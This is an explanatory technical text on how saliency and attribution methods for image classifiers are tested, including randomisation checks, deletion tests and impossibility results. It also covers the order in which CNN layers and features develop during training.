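Attribution methods often disagree about the same network and photograph. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, compared the heatmaps of many methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found an average correlation of 0.48 for ResNet-50 and 0.22 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph, so researchers test the methods indirectly. They damage the network and check whether the heatmap changes, build images for which they know part of the answer, or delete the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest.

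### Randomising the network

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised Inception-v3 block by block, from the class scores down to the first layer, and compared each new heatmap with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. Separately, they trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the training set, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

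Plain gradients and Grad-CAM were sensitive to all of this. Guided backpropagation, which also sets negative values to zero as it passes back through each ReLU, gave almost the same picture even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, did too. These pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network.

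Adebayo and colleagues show how a gradient map can highlight edges even when the network has learned nothing. Their example is a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active after the ReLU. In a uniform area, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Near an edge, their states differ, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random.

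For two other methods, the verdict depended on how the researchers measured similarity. One was the gradient multiplied by the input. The other was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually black, to the photograph $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c\big(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

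Integrated gradients help where a score has levelled off, as in the earlier example, where the "cow" score is $\min(1,h)$ and the evidence from the head is $h=3$. Along a path from $h=0$ to $h=3$, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 afterwards, so integrated gradients assign the head $3 \times 1/3 = 1$, which is its whole effect on the score.

Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 9 and 8 because a white digit covers the last two. Gradients of 1, −1, 2 and −2 give a map of 0, 0, 18 and −16. Random gradients of −2, 1, −1 and 2 give 0, 0, −9 and 16. Both maps show the digit, but its pixels have opposite signs in the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps stayed similar after they had randomised many layers, as long as they ignored the signs. When they kept the signs,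 the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

The result of the test also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a map may reasonably highlight it whether or not the network is trained. They designed tasks in which the maps for trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, each image contained two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from a fixed group of classes that included espresso but not baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but highlighted both objects for an untrained network and for one trained only on ImageNet. It therefore passed the check, as did the plain gradient, and they suggest that the check may be too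 weak to distinguish between methods.

This result is compatible with the finding that guided maps look alike for different classes. The network in this experiment had learned to ignore baboons completely, whereas an ImageNet network recognises both zebras and elephants. Guided backpropagation may show what a network ignores but not which of the objects it recognises supports a particular class.

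Binder and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against using the randomisation test to rank methods. A method that produced new random noise for every network would pass, because two noise maps are never similar. The paper shows that such uninformative maps do score well. It also shows that a faithful map should still highlight some of the same places after the top layers are randomised, because the activations below are unchanged and channels with large activations are likely to contribute strongly to the output even through random weights. Failing the test is therefore a warning, but a method isn't necessarily better because its maps change more.

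### Why some backward rules ignore the later layers

For the $z^+$ rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), there is a mathematical reason for the insensitivity. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write each backward step as multiplication by a matrix. The entry of $M_l$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of unit $j$'s relevance that goes to unit $i$ in the layer below. The whole backward pass is then

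$$R^{(0)} = M_1 M_2 \cdots M_L\, R^{(L)},$$

where $R^{(L)}$ is the relevance at the top and $R^{(0)}$ is the heatmap. Since the $z^+$ rule ignores negative weights, no entry of these matrices is negative.

Multiplying by such a matrix mixes the inputs without subtracting any of them, so different starting points move closer together. For example, suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The table shows the relevance as it passes down the layers from two starting points.

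| Layers passed | Starting from the first unit | Starting from the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

The gap shrinks by a factor of 0.3 at each layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of the same column. One exception is when two columns do not overlap, meaning that two upper units share no inputs. Once the product for the early layers is close to rank 1, the layers above can change only the heatmap's overall brightness, and rescaling the heatmap for display removes that difference. A plain gradient uses weights of both signs, so it need not converge like this.

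A real network has a limited number of layers, so the convergence is incomplete, and methods such as contrastive LRP can use the remaining difference by subtracting one map from another. In the example, subtracting the two results after three layers gives (0.027, −0.027), which still shows where the starting points differed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) instead uses competition between classes, keeping a pixel's attribution only where the chosen class beats the others. In its tests on VGG-16, ordinary LRP still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had random weights, and the competitive version removed much of that outline.

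In their experiments, Sixt and colleagues found the same independence from later layers in several other methods, including guided backpropagation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that the proof does not cover guided backpropagation, because that method keeps negative weights and discards only negative signals. It offers a different explanation, based on how the signals of successive layers align.

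### Images with a known answer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested attribution methods on grids of photographs, with a different class in each cell. They explained the score of one class and measured how much of the positive attribution fell in that class's cell. In the basic version, the network receives the entire grid, so it could use evidence from other cells. In the strict version, they rewired the network so that each class score depends on only one cell, which means any attribution outside that cell is certainly wrong.

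A plain gradient assigns no importance to a pixel that is disconnected from the score, because the derivative with respect to that pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM can assign it importance, because it gives each channel one weight for all positions. Suppose a channel has two cells, one connected to the score and one disconnected, with activations 2 and 5 and gradients 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5, so its map is 1 in the connected cell and 2.5 in the disconnected one. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives 2 and 0.

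Rao and colleagues also noticed that researchers usually compare methods at different layers. Grad-CAM normally explains the last convolutional layer, while gradient times input and integrated gradients explain the pixels. Much of Grad-CAM's lead on the basic grids came from this difference. The other two methods located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM when they were also applied to the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM did worse at earlier layers.

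In a network like ResNet-50, the formulas for Grad-CAM and gradient times activation both reduce to the class activation map at the last feature map. The plain gradient there is the same at every position, so it cannot show which positions matter. Earlier comparisons of Grad-CAM with gradient methods therefore largely compared a deep layer with the input.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, controlled the training data instead of the network. Each image had two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten digit, which determined the label, and the other contained the same uninformative pattern in every image. The digit was at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients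 mostly did not highlight the pattern.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage: the gradient for one image also highlights places where the discriminative feature appears in other images. A single hidden unit is enough to produce it. Let

$$h = \max(0,\ w\cdot x_{\text{top}} + w\cdot x_{\text{bottom}}),$$

and suppose the digit contributes 3 and the pattern 0. The unit is active, so the gradient is $w$ on both blocks, wherever the digit is. The gradient correctly shows that a digit drawn over the pattern would change the output. It does not show which block produced the present output. Multiplying by the input would fix this example, since the contributions then add up to 3 for the digit and 0 for the pattern. Shah and colleagues also found much less leakage in networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to mislead the network. How far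 a gradient can be trusted therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

### Which pixels lie behind a cell of the heatmap

Each cell in a Grad-CAM map has a receptive field far wider than the patch of image it covers when the map is enlarged. A bright cell over a bear's ear may therefore reflect pixels outside the ear, so it doesn't by itself show that the ear mattered.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, checked which pixels influence a cell in practice. They chose one position in the last feature map of ResNet-101 and altered the photograph until the activations there moved towards zero. Each step changes the image by

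$$\bar{x} \leftarrow \bar{x} - \eta\,\frac{\nabla}{\max|\nabla|},$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient of the size of those activations with respect to the pixels and $\eta$ is 1/255, one brightness level. After 500 steps they took the absolute difference between the altered and the original image and blurred it. The result shows which pixels had to change to silence the position.

For a photograph of a bear, some positions in the feature map depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In face recognition networks, positions matched the image area beneath them less closely as depth increased. Positions in the shallowest network responded roughly to that area, but in two deeper networks, positions along the top edge of the feature map depended on the centre of the face.

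Zhang and Günther show this on example images but do not measure how common it is. Their procedure also finds the pixels that silence a position most efficiently, which are not necessarily the ones that activated it. Still, one clear case of a top-edge position that depends on the middle of a face is enough to show that the enlarged map can highlight the wrong place.

Their method, FAME, avoids enlargement by applying the same procedure to the class score and reading the map directly from the changed pixels. They tested it on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The table gives the overlap with a box around the object, at the most lenient of three brightness thresholds. It also gives a score for how quickly removing the top-ranked pixels does damage, where higher means faster.

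| Method | Overlap | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.8% | 0.27 | 1.04 | 2.26 |
| FullGradCAM | 48.8% | 0.25 | 1.02 | 2.29 |
| FAME | 46.1% | 0.43 | 1.15 | 2.17 |

FAME is clearly better at finding the first 10% of pixels but slightly worse by 50%. It is also slow because each map takes hundreds of backward passes, though Zhang and Günther report that using fewer, larger steps changes the maps little.

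### When deleting the top pixels misleads

The insertion and deletion scores described earlier are now a routine check, but two studies from 2026 show how hard they can be to interpret. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, classify hand signs. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, classify plant diseases. The studies share two authors and use small convolutional networks of nearly the same design. Each runs the same test on 200 images, replacing pixels with blurred ones, and compares Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, with a random order of pixels.

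| Test | Hand signs | Plant diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, random order (lower is better) | 0.211 | 0.225 |
| Deletion, the two heatmap methods | 0.081 and 0.110 | 0.356 and 0.340 |
| Insertion, random order (higher is better) | 0.605 | 0.902 |
| Insertion, the two heatmap methods | 0.888 and 0.774 | 0.932 and 0.925 |

Compared with deleting random pixels, deleting the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the network's confidence much faster for hand signs but more slowly for plant diseases. This suggests that the plant-disease heatmaps were worse than chance at finding the pixels the network relied on. They had still passed a randomisation check, because they became nearly uniform when Mandal and colleagues randomised the end of the network.

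Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame, so deleting a compact region can still leave plenty of diseased tissue. A hand is small, so deleting it removes nearly all the evidence. This explains why deleting in the heatmap's order works slowly on leaves, but not why random deletion works faster, since random deletion also leaves plenty of tissue, at least at first.

The random order may have scored well on leaves because its deletions create speckle that confuses the network. It scatters blurred pixels all over a sharp photograph, whereas the heatmap's order creates one smooth patch. Mandal and colleagues' network tolerates blur far better than noise. In a separate test with five levels of distortion, its accuracy stayed above 90% up to the fourth level of blur but fell to 67% at the third level of noise and 20% at the fifth.

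A study of breast scans gives direct evidence that the random order's score depends on the replacement. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran the deletion test four times on the same heatmaps, changing only what replaced the deleted patches. Their classifier is a vision transformer, which allows attention masking. Masking leaves a patch out of the calculation entirely, which ordinary convolutional networks can't do. The table shows the deletion scores, where lower is better.

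| Replacement | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, beyond the normal range | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 |
| White, beyond the normal range | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM's score hardly changes, but the random order's score ranges from 0.355 to 0.512. HiResCAM looks no better than chance with black patches but is clearly better than chance with attention masking. Black patches are so unlike real scans that they disrupt the prediction wherever they fall, which hides the difference between a good order and a bad one.

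Poolpol and colleagues also found it unfair to compare methods that explain a particular class with methods that produce one map for all classes. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes, its deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, so much of its lead came from being given a class to explain. Their ranking of methods may not carry over to convolutional networks, because their classifier has a different architecture and was right on only 57% of scans. The effect of the replacement probably does carry over, because Nieradzik and colleagues found a similar problem in convolutional networks.

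One study tested five networks on three image collections and included two fake heatmaps, uniform random noise and the output of an edge detector. Noise should always rank last, but the deletion score ranked it last in only 2 of the 15 combinations of network and data. Lower deletion scores are better, and noise averaged 0.302 while Grad-CAM averaged 0.310. Insertion into a blurred image ranked noise last in 12 of the 15 combinations.

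Nieradzik and colleagues propose a gentler test. They change every pixel by one brightness level in the direction that, according to the gradient, should hurt the prediction. They then undo the changes in the heatmap's order and measure how quickly the probability recovers. The altered image looks the same as the original to a person and stays close to the training data. Noise ranked last in all 15 combinations. The best scores went to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, and to the plain gradient. These methods may score well because of the test's design, since they measure sensitivity to tiny changes and the test makes tiny changes along the gradient. The test also does not show what would happen if the object were missing.

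Another solution is to replace pixels with plausible content. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) train a generative network to turn an image of one class into a matching image of another, and discard the pair unless the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.8. They then copy the pixels that the heatmap highlights from the original into the converted image. A heatmap is better if the original class's score recovers faster as the copied region grows. This method compares one class with another and needs no grey or black patches. However, it depends on a generator that changes little besides the class, and a copied region can still leave a visible seam.

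Pixel removal has also served to compare layers. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, designed a 24-layer network, FA-CNN, that aims to keep the meaning of each channel stable from layer to layer. Layer $L$ computes

$$X_L = \max\Big(0,\ \big(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh F(X_{L-1})\Big),$$

where $F$ stands for the layer's convolutions. The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so each layer can change the features only a little. Each class score is the average of about six channels in the last layer, and Farvardin and Chapman prove that the average map of those channels is the Grad-CAM map for that class.

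In the FA-CNN paper's removal test on 100 ImageNet classes, maps from layer 24 did better than maps from layer 18, both for FA-CNN's own channels and for Grad-CAM. The paper describes removing the most important pixels first, but it counts a slow loss of accuracy as a success, so the test probably removed the least important ones first. The layer 18 maps may also have done worse even if they represent that layer accurately. The test measures what the final score depends on, so a map that correctly shows evidence in an early layer would do badly if later layers discard that evidence. In a photograph of a stork, for example, the stork channels responded to the grass in the early layers, and the network suppressed this response after layer 9.

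### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Better tests cannot solve every problem, because some questions have no answer in the attributions themselves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem rests on three premises:

1. The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for a baseline.
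2. The method is linear, so the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions.
3. The possible models are flexible enough to behave in almost any way near the image while keeping the same values elsewhere, as neural networks can.

Integrated gradients meet the first two premises, and so does SHAP, which applies Shapley values to the input features. Someone might use such attributions to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise the score. By the theorem, no rule for doing this is better than guessing in the worst case. A rule that correctly recognises 80% of the cases in which the score would rise can also give a false alarm in 80% of the cases in which it would not rise.

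An example with one feature shows why. Let the feature's value be 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image. Consider two models, $f(x) = x$ and a function $g$ that rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The attribution measures the total change from the baseline, which does not determine the slope at the image. If the method is also linear, the argument extends to models that add up one such function per feature.

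The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. In the example, it is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, which correctly describes the effect of small changes but not the effect of removing the feature. The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM either, since its final ReLU discards negative values and the map no longer adds up to a fixed total. The $z^+$ rule preserves the total but is not linear, because it ignores negative contributions. Falling outside the theorem does not make a method good, and the $z^+$ rule has its own proven weakness. The theorem concerns the worst case, so complete and linear methods may still work on networks trained in practice.

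Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether a network needs the pasture to tell a cow from a sheep, researchers can replace the pasture with sand, snow and tarmac and record the difference between the cow and sheep scores each time. The results apply to those backgrounds, and further runs can test others.

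## Observing training: when the features of each layer appear

The methods described so far mostly examine a network after its training has ended. Researchers can also save copies of the weights during training to find out when each feature appears. They usually measure time in epochs, which are full passes through the training images. If a network builds its complex features out of simpler ones, the edge detectors near the input should form before the detectors for faces and wheels.

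### Pictures of features as they form

Zeiler and Fergus projected activations back to pixels at eight points in training, from epoch 1 to epoch 64. They picked feature maps at random from each of the five convolutional layers and showed the strongest activation that any training image produced at each point. The lower layers converged within a few epochs. The upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 epochs of the 70-epoch training run.

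The pictures may exaggerate the difference between layers. A map's picture changes abruptly when a different photograph becomes the one that activates the map most strongly. This is barely visible in layer 1, because an edge looks much the same in any photograph, but the picture for a map that detects dogs' faces can switch from a terrier to a spaniel even if the map itself has changed little. The epoch numbers also depend on the training schedule, because Zeiler and Fergus reduced the step size by hand whenever the validation error stopped improving.

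How complex the late features become depends on the task. Punjabi and Katsaggelos (2017), in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, trained a VGG-16 on four ImageNet classes: tree frog, flamingo, hamburger and pool table. As training went on, they optimised an image to maximise each class score. At epoch 4, when the network classified 83% of validation images correctly, the frog picture consisted of green lines and the flamingo picture of pink shapes. At epoch 23 accuracy was 93%, but the pictures still did not resemble the objects. When the same architecture was trained on all 1,000 classes, the pictures contained recognisable frogs' eyes and flamingos' necks.

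Optimised images may not reliably show how a network processes photographs, and these four classes differ strongly in colour. Still, the result suggests that a network may never develop complex features if colours and simple shapes are enough for the task. A layer could then stop changing early in training only because it had little to learn.

### Comparing a layer with its final state

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, measured how closely a layer in mid-training resembles the same layer at the end. Comparing the two versions unit by unit would miss cases in which the same information has moved to other units, so their method compares combinations of units:

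1. Run a set of images through both versions of the layer and record each channel's values at all positions as one long list.
2. In each version, keep the weighted combinations of channels that account for 99% of the variation, and discard the rest as mostly noise. This step is a singular value decomposition.
3. Find the combination from one version and the combination from the other that correlate most strongly. Then find the next pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This step is canonical correlation analysis.
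4. Average the correlations $\rho_i$ over the pairs:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(m_1, m_2)}\sum_i \rho_i,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of combinations kept in the two versions.

Suppose a layer has a unit $A$ that detects vertical edges and a unit $B$ that detects horizontal ones, and their activations are uncorrelated with equal variance. Later in training, the two units compute $A+B$ and $A-B$ instead. The correlation between any old unit and any new one has an absolute value of only 0.71, but the sum of the new units is $2A$ and their difference is $2B$, so $\bar\rho$ is 1.

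Raghu and colleagues applied this to a plain convolutional network and a residual network, both trained on CIFAR-10. The layers reached their final state roughly in order from the input upward, except for the very top layers. These may be an exception because the labels directly determine what the ten class scores should be, but not what features the middle layers should learn.

Because the method tolerates remixing, it can make a first layer look finished too soon. Before the ReLU, the output of a 3 by 3 colour filter is a weighted sum of 27 pixel values. If the layer has 27 or more different filters, even random ones can be combined to give any such sum, so training can only remix them. Without step 2, the first layer would score 1 before training began. Step 2 makes the score depend somewhat on the actual filters, but a high score still doesn't necessarily mean that edge detectors have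 formed.

Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that shallower layers tend to converge faster than deeper ones. They attribute this to the shallower layers' flatter minima, where the loss changes only gradually with the weights, so the gradient from one step remains a good guide for the next. In a sharp minimum, a step can overshoot, and the next step has to undo part of it.

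Chen and colleagues also found that shallower layers tend to learn the low-frequency components of the target function, while deeper layers tend to learn the high-frequency ones. A low-frequency component changes slowly as the image changes, as when many different photographs all count as "animal". A high-frequency component can change with a small detail, such as the ear shape that distinguishes two breeds. Since networks generally learn low frequencies first, this difference could partly explain the order in which the layers learn.

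A longer training run gave similar results. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) follows a ResNet18 for 1,000 epochs. The test error fell until epoch 13, rose until epoch 42 and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The first layer's filters looked much the same at epochs 13, 42 and 1,000. Of the four layers measured for their balance between shape and texture (the 5th, 9th, 13th and 17th), only the 17th showed a clear transition during training.

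It is less certain that ConvNeXt follows the same order. The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* supports early convergence with studies from 2017 and 2019, but these predate ConvNeXt.

### Settled early or barely moved

A layer can resemble its final state early in training because it learned quickly or because it hardly changed. Suppose one weight rises steadily from 10 to 10.1 during training and another from 10 to 20. Halfway through, the first is at 10.05, within 0.5% of its final value, and the second is at 15, 25% short of its final value. The first weight looks nearly trained, but both have made half of their total change.

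*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists three explanations other researchers have proposed for bottom-up convergence. The deeper layers may move further from their initial values while the shallow layers stay close to theirs. The loss may be smoother with respect to the shallow layers, which is close to Chen and colleagues' explanation. Or the shallow layers' gradients may vanish as the loss shrinks, so that these layers stop changing even if better features exist.

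*Layer-Specific Adaptive Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (Singh, De and colleagues, 2015) describes how gradients can shrink as they pass back through a network, until the shallow layers receive extremely small updates and learn slowly. A shallow layer in such a network could score high on similarity to its final state throughout training and still be the slowest to learn.

Many later networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activations and reduce this problem. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* (2023) analyses each layer's effective learning rate, roughly the size of its updates relative to its weights. The paper proves that with a constant step size these rates become equal across layers over time, even if the gradients differ greatly at first. Unequal updates may therefore explain the order in which layers learn early in training but matter less later.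 The proof does not cover the usual practice of reducing the step size during training.

Pictures of the filters help distinguish the two cases. Untrained filters look like noise, so a first-layer filter that shows a clean edge after a few epochs has learned something. For higher layers, researchers can reset one layer of a trained network to untrained weights and see whether accuracy drops. According to *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, it seems to drop for only some layers. If resetting a layer does not reduce accuracy, its early convergence does little to explain how the network learned its task.

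### Coarse groups before fine ones

The order in which a network learns to separate classes is easier to observe, because it shows in the network's mistakes. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo et al., 2017) examines these mistakes with confusion matrices, which count how often a network mistakes each class for each of the others. The paper orders the 1,000 ImageNet classes so that related ones are adjacent. More than 98% of the mistakes made by trained networks then fall into two blocks, one of natural objects, such as animals and plants, and one of artefacts, such as vehicles and devices. The networks rarely confused the two groups, although their training included no information about which classes belong together.

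When Alsallakh and colleagues trained an AlexNet, both blocks were visible after one epoch. Subgroups appeared within them after the second. By the end of training, most remaining mistakes were between members of narrow groups.

They also averaged each unit's response over the images of each class. In early layers these averages settled within the first two epochs, while deeper layers kept changing. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's features to find out what the layer could separate. Classifiers on early layers sorted images into broad groups almost as well as the network's output did, but the finer groups required deeper layers. In GoogLeNet, for instance, no unit in the first inception block responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, whereas units in the sixth did. Some of these later units also responded strongly to mammals, because they detected a pose that the two groups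 share.

Raghu and colleagues saw a similar order across the layers of a trained ImageNet ResNet. They measured how strongly each layer correlates with the score of a given class. The correlation for "fire truck" rose at an earlier layer than those for four dog breeds. The breeds formed two pairs of similar-looking dogs, and the two breeds in each pair had nearly the same correlation at each layer.

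These findings seem to conflict with those of Doimo and colleagues, who found no grouping into animals and artefacts in the early layers of ResNet-152. The studies used different methods as well as different architectures. A linear classifier can use a few informative directions in a layer and ignore the rest, but nearest neighbours depend on all directions. Early layers can therefore contain the coarse distinction even if nearest neighbours are not grouped by it. Some of this information may not require training, since Hermann and Lampinen could decode shape, texture and colour from untrained networks. A fair test of what an early layer has learned would compare a linear classifier on that layer with one on the same layer with random weights.

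The order across epochs may have a simpler cause. Each ImageNet class has about 1,200 training photographs, so one epoch includes about 2,400 that directly help a network distinguish two breeds of terrier, while all 1.2 million help it distinguish natural objects from artefacts. Almost any learner would therefore learn the coarse distinction first, whether or not it used a hierarchy of features. However, theorists have also derived a coarse-to-fine order for simplified networks.

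### Simple statistics before complex ones

The order of learning can also be described by the complexity of what the network has learned. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) concludes that networks start with an essentially linear classifier and learn more complex functions as training continues. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) looks instead at which properties of the images a network uses.

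They made copies of the CIFAR-10 training set that keep some of its statistics and lose others. For one copy, they calculated each class's average image and pixel covariance, which describes how pairs of pixels vary together. They drew random images with exactly these two properties. These images look like clouds of colour and contain no edges or objects, because sharp structure depends on relations among more than two pixels. They made two other copies with image generators, which also reproduce some of these higher-order statistics.

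Refinetti and colleagues trained the same ResNet18, from the same initial weights, on each copy and on the real photographs, and always tested it on real photographs. The table shows how long training on each copy gave the same accuracy as training on the real photographs.

| Training images | What they preserve of each class | Steps with equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | Average and covariance | about 50 |
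| Images from an older type of generator (WGAN) | Also some higher-order statistics | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | Higher-order statistics more accurately | about 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, a network trained on clouds of colour recognises real cats and ships as well as one trained on photographs of them. With batches of 128 images, 50 steps are about an eighth of an epoch and 2,000 steps are about five epochs out of 200, so the progression mostly takes place at the very start of training.

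The team worked out why this happens for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. If the classes have averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the neuron's weights first turn towards the difference $m$ between them. They then turn towards a corrected version, known as Fisher's linear discriminant:

$$w \propto m = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \text{then} \qquad w \propto \Sigma^{-1} m,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. Suppose that two unrelated features each differ by 1 between the classes, but that the first has a variance of 4 within each class and the second a variance of 1. The neuron begins by weighting them equally. Later it gives the noisier feature only a quarter of the weight of the other.

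In the example, each of the two classes fills a rectangle. The average and covariance describe a rectangle's position and proportions, but not its sharp edges. When higher-order statistics begin to affect the neuron's weights, the weight vector changes direction again, and the neuron eventually separates the two rectangles without error. Its boundary remains a straight line throughout training, so the neuron uses increasingly complex properties of the data without computing a more complex function.

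The order does not seem to depend on the network learning its features from scratch. Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, which presumably already had edge and texture detectors. It learned faster and became more accurate, but still matched the simple copies first. DenseNet121, the small convolutional network LeNet and a vision transformer also followed this order.

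Another experiment tested whether the network was learning finer groups rather than more complex statistics. It combined the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, animals and vehicles, except that birds were grouped with vehicles because birds and ships often have a blue background. One synthetic copy of the training data described each group by a single average and covariance, while another described each of the ten original classes separately. The accuracy of LeNet trained on each copy diverged from that of LeNet trained on real photographs, and it did so at the same step for both copies. Since the finer division into classes did not delay the divergence, the network had evidently begun to use higher-order statistics at that point.

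Equal accuracy does not prove that two networks use the same features, because they could be right about different images. Refinetti and colleagues acknowledge that finer measures are needed, and that they tested neither ImageNet nor individual layers. Their result is about the whole network, so it does not link simple statistics to early layers. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) discusses the single-neuron calculation and compares it to the standard physics technique of starting from a simple Gaussian theory and adding corrections.

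### When regions of an image become informative

Li, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs*, tracked layers and training time together. They treated the list of channel values at one position in a layer as the feature of one region of the image. A learned linear projection turns this list into an arrow $h$ in three-dimensional space, where each class $c$ has its own direction $\mu_c$. The probability that the region indicates class $c$ is

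$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{\pi_c\, e^{\kappa(\lVert h\rVert)\cos(h,\mu_c)}}{\sum_{d}\pi_d\, e^{\kappa(\lVert h\rVert)\cos(h,\mu_d)}},$$

where $\pi_c$ is the overall share of the class and $\kappa$ grows with the length of the arrow. A long arrow close to one class direction is therefore strong evidence for that class, and a short arrow is weak evidence for anything.

For example, suppose there are three equally common classes and an arrow has a cosine of 0.9 with "cat" and 0 with the other two. The probability of "cat" is 0.75 if $\kappa$ is 2, and 0.37 if $\kappa$ is 0.2. Li and colleagues count a region as a knowledge point if its highest probability exceeds 0.4, and call the point reliable if that class is correct. In a photograph of a cat, a head that indicates "cat" is a reliable point, and a sofa that indicates "dog" is an unreliable one.

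They applied this to a VGG-16 trained on ten classes from Tiny ImageNet. The number of knowledge points grew during training in all three layers they examined. Reliable points made up 33% of the total in conv3_3, 46% in conv4_3 and 63% in conv5_3. In the deeper layers, the points also lay on the object more often. Two thirds of the informative-looking regions in conv3_3 pointed to the wrong class, so later layers must combine or correct the evidence from even a well-developed middle layer.

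Part of the improvement with depth comes from larger receptive fields. By the formula given earlier, a position in conv3_3 depends on a square 40 pixels wide and one in conv5_3 on a square 196 pixels wide, which can contain far more than the region's own patch. Li and colleagues also selected regions that were reliable in conv5_3, traced them back through the network, and found that they were not discriminative in the lower layers. This comparison favours conv5_3 because the regions were chosen for their reliability there. The shares of reliable points are better evidence because they do not depend on this selection.

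The projection is also trained to reproduce the similarities the network computes between images, so it can find class information in a layer even if later layers don't use it. Li and colleagues found that their estimates of each region's importance were very similar to Shapley values for conv5_3, which supports the method at least for that layer.

### Does later learning depend on the early layers?

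Early layers settle first, but that does not mean later layers need them to. To test this, researchers have to intervene in training. Raghu and colleagues did so with Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one after another, starting at the input. In a ten-layer network, the first layer would stop changing after 10% of the training time and the fifth after 50%. On CIFAR-10, this saved computation and seemed to improve average accuracy on new images over ten runs.

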